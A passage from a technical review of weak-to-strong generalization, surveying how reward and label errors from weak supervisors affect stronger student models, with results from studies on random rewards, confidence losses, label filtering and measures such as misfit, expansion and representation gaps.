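Here μ measures how steeply the error rises around the truth, and φ is a limit on how strongly the supervisor's bias can push the student away from the truth. The expression is positive while x is greater than φ/μ, so the student improves until it is about that far from the truth and may then stall. Halving the bias halves this distance. The proof covers students that start close to the truth, with a limit between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees depending on the function that turns a direction into an answer. In simulations, students could start up to about 50 degrees away.

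The ratio φ/μ is the same for any two students that start close enough, so in this theory a threshold on the supervisor's bias would hold for both. A student that starts too far away fails with every supervisor, so its results are not evidence about other students. However, the theory leaves out most of the differences between real models, and its threshold applies to the supervisor's bias, which an error rate doesn't measure.

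Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. In both the Pythia and OLMo families, weak-to-strong training failed with early checkpoints and worked with later ones. They call the change between the two a phase transition.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a similar change in reinforcement learning. The students were OLMo-2 checkpoints trained on artificial grade-school math problems. Some received correct rewards for their answers, while others received random rewards regardless of whether they were right.

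| Stage of pretraining | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Hardly any improvement | Hardly any improvement |
| Later | Improvement | No comparable improvement |
| Mid-training, a late stage | Improvement | High accuracy in some runs |

An early checkpoint would have a flat tolerance curve because even perfect rewards hardly help it. Reward errors matter at the later stage, and by mid-training some runs don't need correct rewards at all. A small model with little pretraining is therefore a poor substitute for a thoroughly trained one, even if they have the same design.

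### Three models with the same reward errors

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained three student models under the same range of reward errors. The models trained on 57,000 math problems, and a program gave each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. For a chosen share of the problems, the researchers instead gave every wrong attempt 1 and every right attempt 0. They tested the models on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

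| Student | Results on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 75.85% with correct rewards and 72.02% with 40% swapped; training collapsed at 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | About as good with 40% swapped as with correct rewards, but slower to learn |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Far below the Qwen models even with correct rewards; 0% with 30% swapped |

If a student may lose at most five points, Qwen-2.5-7B tolerates 40% swapped rewards and Llama-3.1-8B tolerates less than 30%. The Qwen scores are the best reached during training, so they may be slightly too high. A threshold measured on the smaller 3B model would have worked for the 7B model. Using it for Llama would have meant accepting rewards that severely damaged the student's performance, even though Llama was the largest of the three models.

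Within the Qwen family, the result didn't extend to a different task. Lv and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a collection of open-ended requests with pairs of responses, and used them to train the two Qwen students. They then had GPT-4o judge which 7B student responded better to each of 200 requests. The student trained with an 85% accurate reward model had a net lead of only 4 percentage points over the one trained with a 75% accurate model, but 25 points over the one trained with a 65% accurate model.

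For the 7B student, 25% error did little harm, but 35% did a lot. The model with 35% error also gave most responses similar scores, which weakens the training signal, so wrong rankings may not explain the whole drop.

The 3B student failed to learn from these reward models. Its responses grew longer at first and then collapsed to a few words. A developer who tested the 3B student first might have rejected a reward model that worked for the 7B student. Errors in the rewards may not have caused the collapse, because other researchers have seen the same collapse when a task is too hard for the model. Adding a small reward for phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning, such as "let me check", allowed the 3B student to learn.

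Those phrases are central to Lv and colleagues' explanation of why the Qwen models did so well in math. A solution with a wrong final answer often contains sensible reasoning, so rewarding it by mistake can still encourage a useful habit. To test this, they rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B only for using 40 such phrases and ignored its answers. It reached 70.21% on MATH-500, but its score later fell because its reasoning became so long that it ran out of space before answering. On this account, a model that learned to reason in pretraining needs little correct feedback, whereas Llama had less reasoning ability for the rewards to bring out.

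### Rewards that contain no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found an even more extreme case in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialized in mathematics. Random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Another version of the paper also gives results for other kinds of reward:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
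|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer most of the model's own attempts agreed on | 27.1 points |
| An answer that matched an incorrect label | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 points |
| The required format | 13.8 points |

The rewards that worked for Qwen often produced no gains for Llama3 or OLMo2.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in the training method GRPO. GRPO raises the probability of attempts with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of the others. When rewards are random, these changes should cancel out on average. But clipping blocks further change once a word's probability has moved too far in one update, for example by more than 20% of its starting value.

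The safeguard blocks further changes once a word's probability has risen or fallen by 20%. A word with a probability of 0.9 can't rise that far, since probabilities can't exceed 1, so the safeguard only blocks further decreases, at 0.72. For a word with a probability of 0.02, it blocks further increases at 0.024. Random rewards therefore tend to reinforce what the model already does often. For example, Qwen2.5-Math often reasons through a problem by writing computer code without running it, and under random rewards the share of its solutions that do this rose from 65% to more than 90%. Reinforcing a habit that helps with math will improve the model's score, but another model family may have no such habit to reinforce.

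Researchers dispute the explanation. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes the model more confident, but find that confidence alone isn't enough to improve its results. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards lead Qwen to recall answers it memorized in pretraining. If so, the gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence of improvement on new problems. Chen and colleagues argue that such rewards can also help when the model hasn't seen the test material.

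The reported gains may be too large. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including this one, with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. *Spurious Rewards*, a review by the chip company Graphcore, gives the starting score as 49.4% in the paper and 64.3% elsewhere. Measured from the higher score, random rewards would have added only 6.5 points and correct rewards 14.2. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the higher score may come from different prompts. *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), from the research lab of the investment firm Bridgewater, disputes the broader claim that this kind of training withstands noisy data.

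Even knowing a model's family isn't enough to predict its tolerance. Qwen-2.5-7B collapsed when Lv and colleagues swapped half of its rewards, which makes them completely random. Shao and colleagues also trained a Qwen model on random rewards, and it improved. But they used a different Qwen model, training algorithm and way of randomizing the rewards, and any of these could explain the improvement.

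A student that improves with random rewards will make almost any supervisor look adequate. A developer should therefore include a run with random rewards. If the student meets the standard in that run too, its success is not evidence that the supervisor is adequate.

### Why one error rate affects students differently

In principle, swapping fewer than half of the rewards should only slow learning, for the same reason as with randomly flipped labels. Llama's collapse at 30% doesn't fit this simple argument. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, models training as a competition between recurring ways of reasoning to study when reward errors only slow learning and when they reverse it.

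A possible reason is that the share of false rewards depends on how often the student is right. If 30% of rewards are swapped at random, the calculation is:

| Student's attempts that are right | Rewards that go to wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 5% | 89% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 10% |

A student that is usually right gets mostly deserved rewards, which helps it improve further, while one that is usually wrong gets mostly undeserved rewards and has to learn from the small advantage that correct answers still have. But Qwen-2.5-7B also started at only about 5% on MATH-500 and recovered, so the starting score can't be the whole explanation. Its score may have been low partly because it hadn't yet learned to present its answers in the expected form, which is quick to learn.

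The same errors in the answer key also affect students differently. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* explains that a label influences this kind of training only if the student can produce an answer that matches it. Suppose the key gives 12 for a problem whose answer is 15. A student that never answers 12 gets no reward on that problem and learns nothing from it, while a student that sometimes reaches 12 by mistake is rewarded for the mistake.

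If the developer knows how often the verifier errs, correcting the rewards can also raise the tolerance. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, use separate rates for wrong answers that the verifier accepts and right answers that it rejects. One of their methods makes the rewards correct on average, which is possible with the standard formula

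corrected reward = (reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

where a is the share of wrong answers accepted and b the share of right answers rejected. With a = 10% and b = 30%, an accepted answer earns 1.5 and a rejected one −0.17. Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong answers 0. Individual rewards are still noisy, so the student needs more attempts than with a perfect verifier, and estimating a and b takes clean labels.

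### A training term for confident predictions

The training method also changes how much label error a student tolerates in ordinary fine-tuning. The confidence loss, the term that Burns and colleagues added to encourage confident predictions, lets a student hold on to its own answer when it disagrees with the weak label. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* writes it, the student trains toward a mixture:

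target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 1 if its prediction is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and α is usually 0.5. Suppose the supervisor gives a science answer a 10% probability of being correct and the student gives it 80%. With a threshold of 50%, the student's answer counts as 1, so the target is 0.55, the average of 1 and 0.1. Ordinary fine-tuning would push the student's prediction toward 0.1 and reverse its answer. With α at 0.5, the weak label can lower the student's confidence but can't reverse its answer.

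Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor, helps when the student's disagreements are mostly right. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, the results were slightly worse than without it. A developer who compared the two methods on a small student would therefore have chosen ordinary fine-tuning and missed most of the improvement available with the large one.

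With the confidence loss, stopping training at the right moment also mattered less. When the gap between the models was large, using clean labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop raised PGR by 15 points with ordinary fine-tuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that the size of the gap doesn't reliably predict whether the term will help. Its experiments used Qwen-14B as the student and either GPT-2 or the more capable Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor. The last column gives results for the paper's own method, which uses weak labels only for some questions.

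| Task and supervisor | Supervisor | Ordinary fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% |
| SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.6% |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% |
| BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 83.9% |

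On BoolQ, the confidence loss hurt performance when the capability gap between supervisor and student was larger and helped when it was smaller, the reverse of the pattern from 2023. The student may have learned to make poor predictions from GPT-2's labels early in training, and the confidence loss would then have reinforced them.

If the company needed 82% on BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B would be an inadequate supervisor with ordinary fine-tuning but an adequate one with the confidence loss, even though its error rate is about 21% in both cases. Adding one term to the training loss would have raised the student's tolerance for this kind of error from below 21% to above it.

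### Training on only some of the weak labels

The selective method uses the weak supervisor's label only when the student is not confident that it knows the answer. The researchers first train the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question, using other datasets with known answers. If the predicted probability is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label averaged with the labels of similar questions.

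This method gave the best result in all six rows of the table. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor on BoolQ, PGR was 41%, compared with 18% for ordinary fine-tuning and 31% for the method without the step that identifies what the student knows. The supervisor's overall error rate matters less with this method because the student ignores the supervisor's labels on questions it probably knows.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues examine the supervisor instead. They use questions with known answers to train a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity after it answers, whether the answer is right. The network then ranks the supervisor's labels on new questions, and the student trains only on the top-ranked labels.

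This filter made the difference for OLMo2-13B, which had gained almost nothing from unfiltered labels. The researchers compared several ways of choosing labels:

| How they chose the weak labels | OLMo2-13B's accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 74.7% |
| The supervisor was confident | 75.1% |
| Two supervisors agreed | 76.7% |
| The supervisor was confident after seeing five worked examples | 77.9% |
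| A separate reward model scored the answer highly | 78.4% |
| The new filter | 80.9% |
| Clean labels instead of weak ones | 81.2% |

If a loss of three points is permitted, the student needs 78.2%. The same supervisor is inadequate with the first four methods and adequate with the next two. With this filter, all eight students in the earlier table scored within a point of their results with clean labels.

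In the main test of the filter on multiple-choice questions, 98% of the selected labels were right, although the supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, got only about half of its test questions right. When a method filters labels, the developer should compare the threshold with the error rate of the labels the filter keeps. Using the supervisor's overall error rate instead could lead the developer to reject a model whose good labels are easy to find.

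The filter needs clean labels from a similar task. It also worked less well when the form of the task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. A developer who measures the filter's success on one task can't assume the same supervisor will be adequate on another.

Discarding every doubtful label may not be the best way to select training examples. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) sorts labels for steps of biological reasoning into four groups, based on whether several supervisors agree about a step and whether they agree about similar steps. It then chooses training examples so that each group is about equally common, since examples on which all the supervisors agree may be too easy for a model to learn much from. It can also exclude particular groups of labels from training.

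Some methods ask the strong model to rewrite the weak labels instead of selecting among them. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that, under their assumptions, neither this nor training directly on the weak labels reaches the right answer, even with unlimited data. The strong model has to infer from the weak labels which of several possible tasks is wanted. If it guesses wrong for 10% of questions, about 10% of the new labels will reflect the wrong task, and adding more questions won't reduce that share. How often this happens depends on the strong model as well as the supervisor, so an error limit for rewritten labels would also need checking on each new strong model.

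### Testing whether a threshold carries over

None of these experiments measures how often applying one student's threshold to another leads to the wrong verdict on a supervisor. Lv and colleagues come closest. They tested three students at the same swap rates, but they chose the errors at random and didn't use one student's threshold to judge real supervisors for the others. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used real weak labels and eight students, but their multiple-choice comparison had only one main supervisor per family, which is too few to test a threshold.

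A proper transfer test would go as follows:

1. Choose one cheap student as the source and several stronger students as targets. The targets should include larger models from the same family, models from other families and, if possible, checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining.
2. Collect about 20 real weak supervisors. Their error rates should range from clearly acceptable to clearly too high, with many near the expected threshold, and some should have similar rates but make different kinds of mistakes.
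3. State the adequacy standard, the number of labels and the training method before seeing any results. For example, each student might be allowed to lose three points compared with its own strong ceiling.
4. Measure the source student's tolerance curve and set the threshold. Do this once with random errors and once with errors that imitate the supervisors' patterns.
5. Train the source and every target on each supervisor's labels, several times each, and score them on clean test labels.
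6. For each target, count the supervisors that the threshold wrongly accepted and those it wrongly rejected.

The results for one target might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Target meets the standard | Target fails |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error rate is within the threshold | 9 | 3 |
| Supervisor's error rate is above the threshold | 2 | 6 |

Of the 12 supervisors the threshold accepted, 3 were inadequate. It also wrongly rejected 2 of the 11 adequate ones. Since 9 of all 20 supervisors were inadequate, using the threshold lowers the failure rate among accepted supervisors from 45% to 25%. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. For a filter that blocks dangerous requests, wrongly accepting a supervisor would usually be worse than wrongly rejecting one.

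Training the source student on the same labels helps explain the three wrong acceptances. If the source also fails with one of those supervisors, the curve was wrong about the effect of that supervisor's errors, and the change of student didn't cause the failure. If the source succeeds and the target fails, the tolerance didn't hold for the target. The comparison also shows whether a developer would do better to skip the curve and use the source student's result with each supervisor as the prediction for the target.

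A developer has to repeat the whole procedure on several tasks and with each training method they might use. The confidence loss alone could change the verdicts, possibly for the target models but not for the source model.

In a small test, even if all 12 accepted supervisors turned out to be adequate, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 accepted supervisors without a failure, and more if many of them came from the same family and made similar mistakes. Testing just 20 supervisors on four targets, with three runs per pairing, requires 240 training runs, plus 60 for the source student and the runs for the curves and ceilings. Researchers could do this with small models, but they would then have to show that the result also holds for large ones.

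## Measures that compare the supervisor with the student

An error threshold describes the supervisor alone, so a developer has to check it again for every new student. The alternative is to measure something about the pair. Four such measures have some theory or evidence behind them, and they differ in what the developer needs to compute them:

| Measure | What it compares | When | Clean labels |
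|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit | The trained student's predictions and the weak labels | After training | Needed to predict the student's error |
| Expansion | Examples the supervisor mislabels and similar ones it labels correctly | Before training, but the guarantee also uses the trained student | Needed |
| Representation gap | What the two models' internal features can express | Before training | Not needed |
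| Chance-adjusted similarity | The answers of the supervisor and the untrained student | Before training | Needed to estimate both models' accuracy |

### Misfit as a guaranteed improvement

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a trained student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit between the student and its weak labels.

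The result is about regression, where models predict numbers instead of choosing between answers. It measures both error and misfit as mean squared differences, and it has three conditions:

- Of all the prediction rules available to the student, training finds the one closest to the weak labels.
- The available rules form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also available. This is true if the developer leaves the pretrained features alone and trains only a final layer that adds them up with weights.
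- The correct rule is available to the student.

Suppose the models estimate the value of two identical apartments, each worth 4 (in hundreds of thousands of dollars). The supervisor values them at 1 and 5. The student's features cover only size and location, which are the same for both, so it has to give both the same value. The value closest to the weak labels is 3.

On a graph with one apartment's value on each axis, the rules available to the student form a diagonal line. The truth is at (4, 4), on the line, and the supervisor is at (1, 5), off the line. Training moves the student to the point on the line nearest the supervisor, which is (3, 3).

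| | Differences for the two apartments | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and truth (supervisor's error) | 3 and 1 | 5 |
| Supervisor and student (misfit) | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Student and truth (student's error) | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle, so the three points form a right triangle. By the Pythagorean theorem, 5 = 4 + 1, so the student's error equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

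The general proof works the same way. Let w, s and y be the supervisor's, the student's and the true values, and let E stand for the average over all examples. Then

E(w − y)² = E(w − s)² + E(s − y)² + 2 · E[(w − s)(s − y)]

The last term can't be negative. Because the set is convex and contains the truth, the student could take a small step toward the truth without leaving the set. If the last term were negative, that step would also bring the student closer to the weak labels, so training would not have stopped where it did. Dropping the term leaves

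student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The formula can fail when the correct rule is not available to the student. Suppose the owner has renovated the second apartment, which is now worth 6, and the student's features don't record renovations. A perfect supervisor values the apartments at 4 and 6, and the student trained on those labels values both at 5. The misfit is 1 and the supervisor's error is 0, so the formula puts the student's error at no more than −1, which is impossible. The student's actual error is 1, because it departed from labels that were correct.

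Charikar and colleagues saw the same reversal in simulations. When an eight-layer network learned from a two-layer one, the student's improvement over its supervisor almost exactly equaled the misfit. When they swapped the two networks, the misfit instead equaled the amount by which the student did worse than its supervisor. The misfit also corresponded to a loss when the eight-layer network was the student but both networks had pretrained on very little data, because the larger network had learned worse features than the smaller one. A developer therefore has to know which model has the better features for the task before treating misfit as improvement, and can't tell this from size alone.

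A second theorem covers the case where the student can closely approximate the correct rule but not match it, and where the number of labels is limited. Both conditions add error terms to the bound. The terms for limited data shrink only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving those terms takes 16 times as many labels.

### Using misfit to choose a supervisor

The bound suggests training the student on each supervisor's labels, subtracting the misfit from that supervisor's error, and picking the supervisor with the smallest difference. Charikar and colleagues tried this on three datasets about the physical properties of molecules. The student used features from MolBERT, a model pretrained on molecules, and learned from eight much smaller models whose width, the number of features in each layer, ranged from 8 to 96.

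| Dataset | Supervisor the rule picked | Its student's error | Best supervisor | Its student's error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | Width 96 | 1.07 | Width 96 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| ESOL | Width 96 | 1.39 | Width 96 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| FreeSolv | Width 32 | 5.00 | Width 64 | 3.84 | 0.57 |

The last column follows from the published averages for all eight supervisors. It would be 1 if the rule had ranked them in exactly the order of their students' errors.

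On FreeSolv, the rule chose the fourth best of the eight supervisors, and that supervisor's student had an error 30% higher than the lowest. On ESOL, the rule chose the best supervisor but ranked the one with width 24 last, even though that supervisor's student was the fourth best.

Choosing the widest supervisor would have worked just as well on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv, the student trained by the widest supervisor had an error of 4.78, slightly lower than with the rule's choice, but results varied so much between splits of the data that this difference means little. The test therefore doesn't show that misfit is a better guide than the supervisor's width.

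The bound also failed in all 24 cases, because the student's average error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit. For several supervisors, the difference was negative. Charikar and colleagues conclude that the additional error terms were not negligible. The rule can therefore help rank supervisors, but it can't show whether a student reaches a required level of performance.

The more basic problem is that the rule requires the supervisor's true error, which can be measured only with clean labels. By then the developer has also trained the student, and could use the same labels to measure the student's error without relying on any of the three conditions.

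Misfit alone can't replace the missing labels. In the example with two identical apartments, a supervisor that gives 3 and 5 has a misfit of 1, and one that gives 1 and 7 has a misfit of 9. Both produce a perfect student, because both average 4. If the conditions hold, a developer without clean labels can conclude that the supervisor's error is at least as large as the misfit, since the student's error can't be below zero. A large misfit therefore shows that the supervisor's labels are poor, but not that the student is.

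### Misfit for probabilities and definite answers

Most weak-to-strong experiments use classification, which Charikar and colleagues' theorems don't cover. Part of the argument does extend to probabilities. Information theory measures how far one set of probabilities is from another by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(a‖b), which depends on the order of the two. Suppose the student's available predictions form a convex set that includes the true probabilities y, and training finds the s in that set with the smallest D(s‖w). A standard theorem then gives a bound of the same form:

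D(y‖s) ≤ D(y‖w) − D(s‖w)

However, ordinary fine-tuning on a supervisor's probabilities minimizes D(w‖s), with the two in the opposite order, and the bound can then fail. Suppose the correct probability is 0.8 for two examples that look the same to the student, and the supervisor gives 0.9 and 0.4. Fine-tuning moves the student's prediction to the average, 0.65. The student's divergence from the truth, added over the two examples, is 0.11, while the bound allows only 0.03.

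For definite yes-or-no answers, the student's corrections and its new mistakes both count as disagreement, so

student's error = supervisor's error − disagreement + 2 · new mistakes

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 30% of examples and the student disagrees with it on 20%. The student's error rate is then 10% if every disagreement is a correction, 30% if half are new mistakes, and 50% if all are new mistakes. The disagreement rate is therefore informative only with a rough idea of how many new mistakes the student makes.

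Charikar and colleagues still expect misfit to explain part of the improvement in classification. They note that the confidence loss used by Burns and colleagues made students agree less with their supervisors, and they suggest that a version of the theorem for classification would need a similar loss term.

### When a student can't copy mistakes without making others

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) start from the idea that an example the supervisor mislabels often resembles others it labels correctly. A student that treats similar examples alike can't learn the mistake without also getting the others wrong.

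Lang and colleagues give the example of a supervisor with two rules: a review containing "incredible" is positive, and a review containing "horrible" is negative. A student that only counts words can reproduce these labels perfectly by looking for those two words, but it then has no basis for labeling any other review. A student that uses pretrained sentence features can't isolate the two words so easily. If "an incredible waste of money" has almost the same features as several complaints correctly labeled negative, the student will tend to label it negative too. Lang and colleagues found that this kind of student did better than the rules and also did reasonably well on reviews that contain neither word.

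The theory makes this precise with three definitions:

- Every example has a neighborhood of similar examples. These could be paraphrases of a text, or examples with nearly the same features.
- A student is robust at an example if it gives the same answer to every example in the neighborhood.
- The expansion factor c, between 0 and 1, describes how closely the mislabeled examples are connected to the correctly labeled ones. If the student is right and robust on a share u of the correctly labeled examples, the neighborhoods of those examples must contain more than a share c · u of the mislabeled ones.

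The definitions apply separately to the examples of each true class. The third has to hold only when u is above a certain minimum.

In the earlier example, supervisor D labels 300 angry urgent complaints correctly and mislabels 200 polite ones. If c is 0.9 and the student gets 285 of the 300 angry complaints right (95%), the neighborhoods of those 285 contain more than 85.5% of the polite complaints, or more than 171. A student that is robust on the 285 must also call these polite complaints urgent, even though D labeled them all "not urgent".

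That depends on features that put polite and angry complaints about the same problem close together. If a student's features mostly reflect tone, polite complaints have only polite neighbors, so the expansion factor is close to zero and nothing prevents the student from copying D.

Lang and colleagues' main bound for correcting mistakes, for a student that is robust everywhere, is

student's error ≤ disagreement + η · (1 − 1.5c)

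where η is the supervisor's error rate within the class. For urgent complaints, D's error rate is 40%. If c is 0.9 and the student disagrees with 30% of D's labels for them, its error rate is at most 30% − 14% = 16%. If c is 0, the bound is simply the disagreement plus the supervisor's error, which is no guarantee of improvement at all.

Disagreement raises this bound, whereas misfit lowers the bound for squared error. The two results are consistent because, under Charikar and colleagues' conditions, a student can depart from its labels only in ways that help. A classifier's disagreements may be new mistakes, so Lang and colleagues count them against the student and derive the guaranteed improvement from the expansion factor.

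The bound gets worse quickly if the student isn't fully robust, because it gains an extra term equal to the share of examples where the student isn't robust multiplied by 2η/(1 − 2η), where η is the supervisor's error rate. The multiplier is 0.67 at a 20% error rate, 4 at 40%, and 9 at 45%. For D, five percent of such examples would add 20 points and leave almost nothing of the guarantee. Lang and colleagues also prove versions that only require the student to give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbors. The theory applies only when the supervisor's error rate is below 50% in every class, so it doesn't cover a supervisor that misses most cases of a rare category.

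### Checking expansion on real data

Lang and colleagues apply the expansion condition only to groups of examples on which some available student would be right and robust, rather than to every possible group. They prove that, with this limit, a finite sample is enough to check the condition. They also present evidence that it holds on real data, though they describe their experiments as limited in scope.

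Applying the definition to a new supervisor takes these steps:

1. Collect examples with clean labels and separate those the supervisor labels correctly from those it mislabels.
2. Decide what counts as a neighbor, such as a paraphrase that a language model writes.
3. For each of many possible students, find the correctly labeled examples on which it is right and robust, and work out the share of the mislabeled examples in their neighborhoods.
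4. Divide that share by the share of correctly labeled examples the student got right, and use the lowest result as an estimate of c.

The second step leaves much to the developer's judgment. If neighborhoods are narrow, c is low because few mislabeled examples have a correctly labeled neighbor. Widening them raises c but makes students less likely to be robust. A developer who tried several definitions of a neighborhood and kept the most favorable result would overestimate the guarantee.

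The check also uses clean labels on examples the supervisor gets wrong. If the supervisor's error rate is 10%, 500 clean labels will include only about 50 such examples, and splitting them by class leaves fewer in each class. The condition is probably more useful for explaining why a supervisor's mistakes did or didn't spread to the student than for approving a supervisor in advance.

### What the student can express and the supervisor can't

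Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object that in this kind of explanation, all of the improvement comes from the student's failure to fit the wrong labels. But large networks can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still do better than their supervisor on new examples. The paper's theory covers both students that fit the wrong labels and students that don't, and it leads to a measure that requires no labels for the task.

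A pretrained model turns each input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation. In the theory, as in Charikar and colleagues', fine-tuning only learns how to weight those numbers. Given n training examples, whether a model can learn a particular list of n correct answers, one for each example, depends on its representations of those examples. If two examples have nearly the same representation, the model will have difficulty giving them very different answers.

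The calculation starts with a table K of n rows and n columns. The entry for two examples is the inner product of their representations, found by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Xue and colleagues use only the principal part of each representation, roughly the directions in which it varies most, because what a model learns through the other directions doesn't carry over to new examples. They then define a projection matrix for each model:

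P = (K/n) · (K/n + βI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and β stands for everything that keeps the model from fitting its labels exactly, such as a penalty on large weights. Multiplying a list of answers by P keeps the part that the model can express. If a pattern of answers has strength (eigenvalue) λ in K/n, P multiplies it by λ/(λ + β). With β at 0.1, a pattern of strength 1 keeps 91% of its size, and one of strength 0.01 keeps 9%.

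Let P_w be the supervisor's matrix and P_s the student's. Then I − P_w keeps what the supervisor can't express, and multiplying the result by P_s keeps the part of it that the student can. If y is the list of correct answers, the theory says that

mean squared gap ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

The left side is the difference between the weakly trained student's predictions and the ceiling model's, so this measure is relevant to the standard that the student should come close to the strong ceiling.

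The formula still includes the correct answers, so Xue and colleagues remove them by using the operator norm ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, the largest factor by which the combined matrix can multiply the magnitude of any list of answers. It is near 0 if the supervisor can express everything the student can, and near 1 if the student can easily express some pattern that the supervisor can't express at all. For a given student, a lower number suggests a better supervisor.

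A small example in the paper shows why the student doesn't pick up some of the supervisor's mistakes. The student's main feature is the correct answer itself, which varies around zero with a variance of 1. The supervisor's main feature is 60% signal and 40% noise by variance. The supervisor's best prediction is 0.6 times the correct answer plus some noise, which gives an error of 0.40. The student fits these labels almost perfectly during training, but its error on new examples is only 0.16. It learns to predict 0.6 times the correct answer because its main feature can express that. It memorizes the noise through minor features, which have almost no effect on its answers to new examples.

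In this example, the norm is √0.4, or about 0.63, which gives an upper limit of 0.40 on the student's error. That limit is no better than the supervisor's own error and far above the student's true error of 0.16. The norm reflects the worst task for the pair, and the actual task may be much easier.

### Results for 200 supervisors

Xue and colleagues tested the measure in three setups. In each, they kept one student and varied the supervisor.

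| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small models with three widths and 1 to 50 rounds of pretraining | The same three molecular datasets | Final layer only |
| NV-Embed-v2, which turns texts into lists of numbers | 22 other models of the same kind | Two language datasets | Final layer only |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews and everyday reasoning | Whole model |

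Xue and colleagues report a strong rank correlation between the norm and the student's error in all three setups. The last setup is the hardest test because the theory assumes fixed representations, and training the whole model changes them. As a substitute, they used the pretrained models' internal activations. The lowest correlation across the settings they tried in this setup was about 0.6.

A correlation of 0.6 would help narrow a long list of candidates but is a weak basis for a final choice. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, a measure with that correlation would rank a random pair of supervisors correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 86% for a correlation of 0.9.

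The norm also provided information that model size didn't. Among the 150 small models, some with a width of 64 supervised better than some with a width of 128, probably because they had been pretrained for longer, and the norm reflected this difference. Among the smaller language models in the last setup, size was a poor guide to the student's error, but the norm still tracked it.

The published correlations may have depended on labels. The calculation has settings for the strength of regularization and how much of each representation counts as principal. For Qwen-7B, Xue and colleagues tried up to 98 combinations on each dataset and reported the best. Finding the best combination requires clean labels, because it depends on the students' true errors. Someone without clean labels would have to reuse settings from other tasks and should expect a correlation closer to the lowest one than to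 the best. With the 22 text-embedding models, some settings gave noticeably lower correlations.

The measure's main weakness is that it ignores the labels. If a company wants to sort the same complaints by urgency and by whether the customer is likely to cancel, the norm is the same for both tasks, although the supervisor may be good at one and useless at the other. The norm also stays the same if somebody trains the supervisor on reversed labels, so that it calls urgent complaints "not urgent" and vice versa. No measure that ignores the labels can be reliable for every task. This one is most useful for comparing supervisors that were all trained the same way on correct labels, as in these experiments.

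It also requires access to both models' internal representations, so it can't be used with many commercial models, which only return answers, or with human supervisors, for whom nobody can compute P_w.

### Similar mistakes beyond chance

Answers are easier to obtain than representations. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of the supervisor and the student before weak-to-strong training. Plain agreement is misleading for this purpose because two accurate models often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. On yes-or-no questions, two models that err independently agree 82% of the time if each is 90% accurate, but only 50% of the time if each is 50% accurate.

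Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

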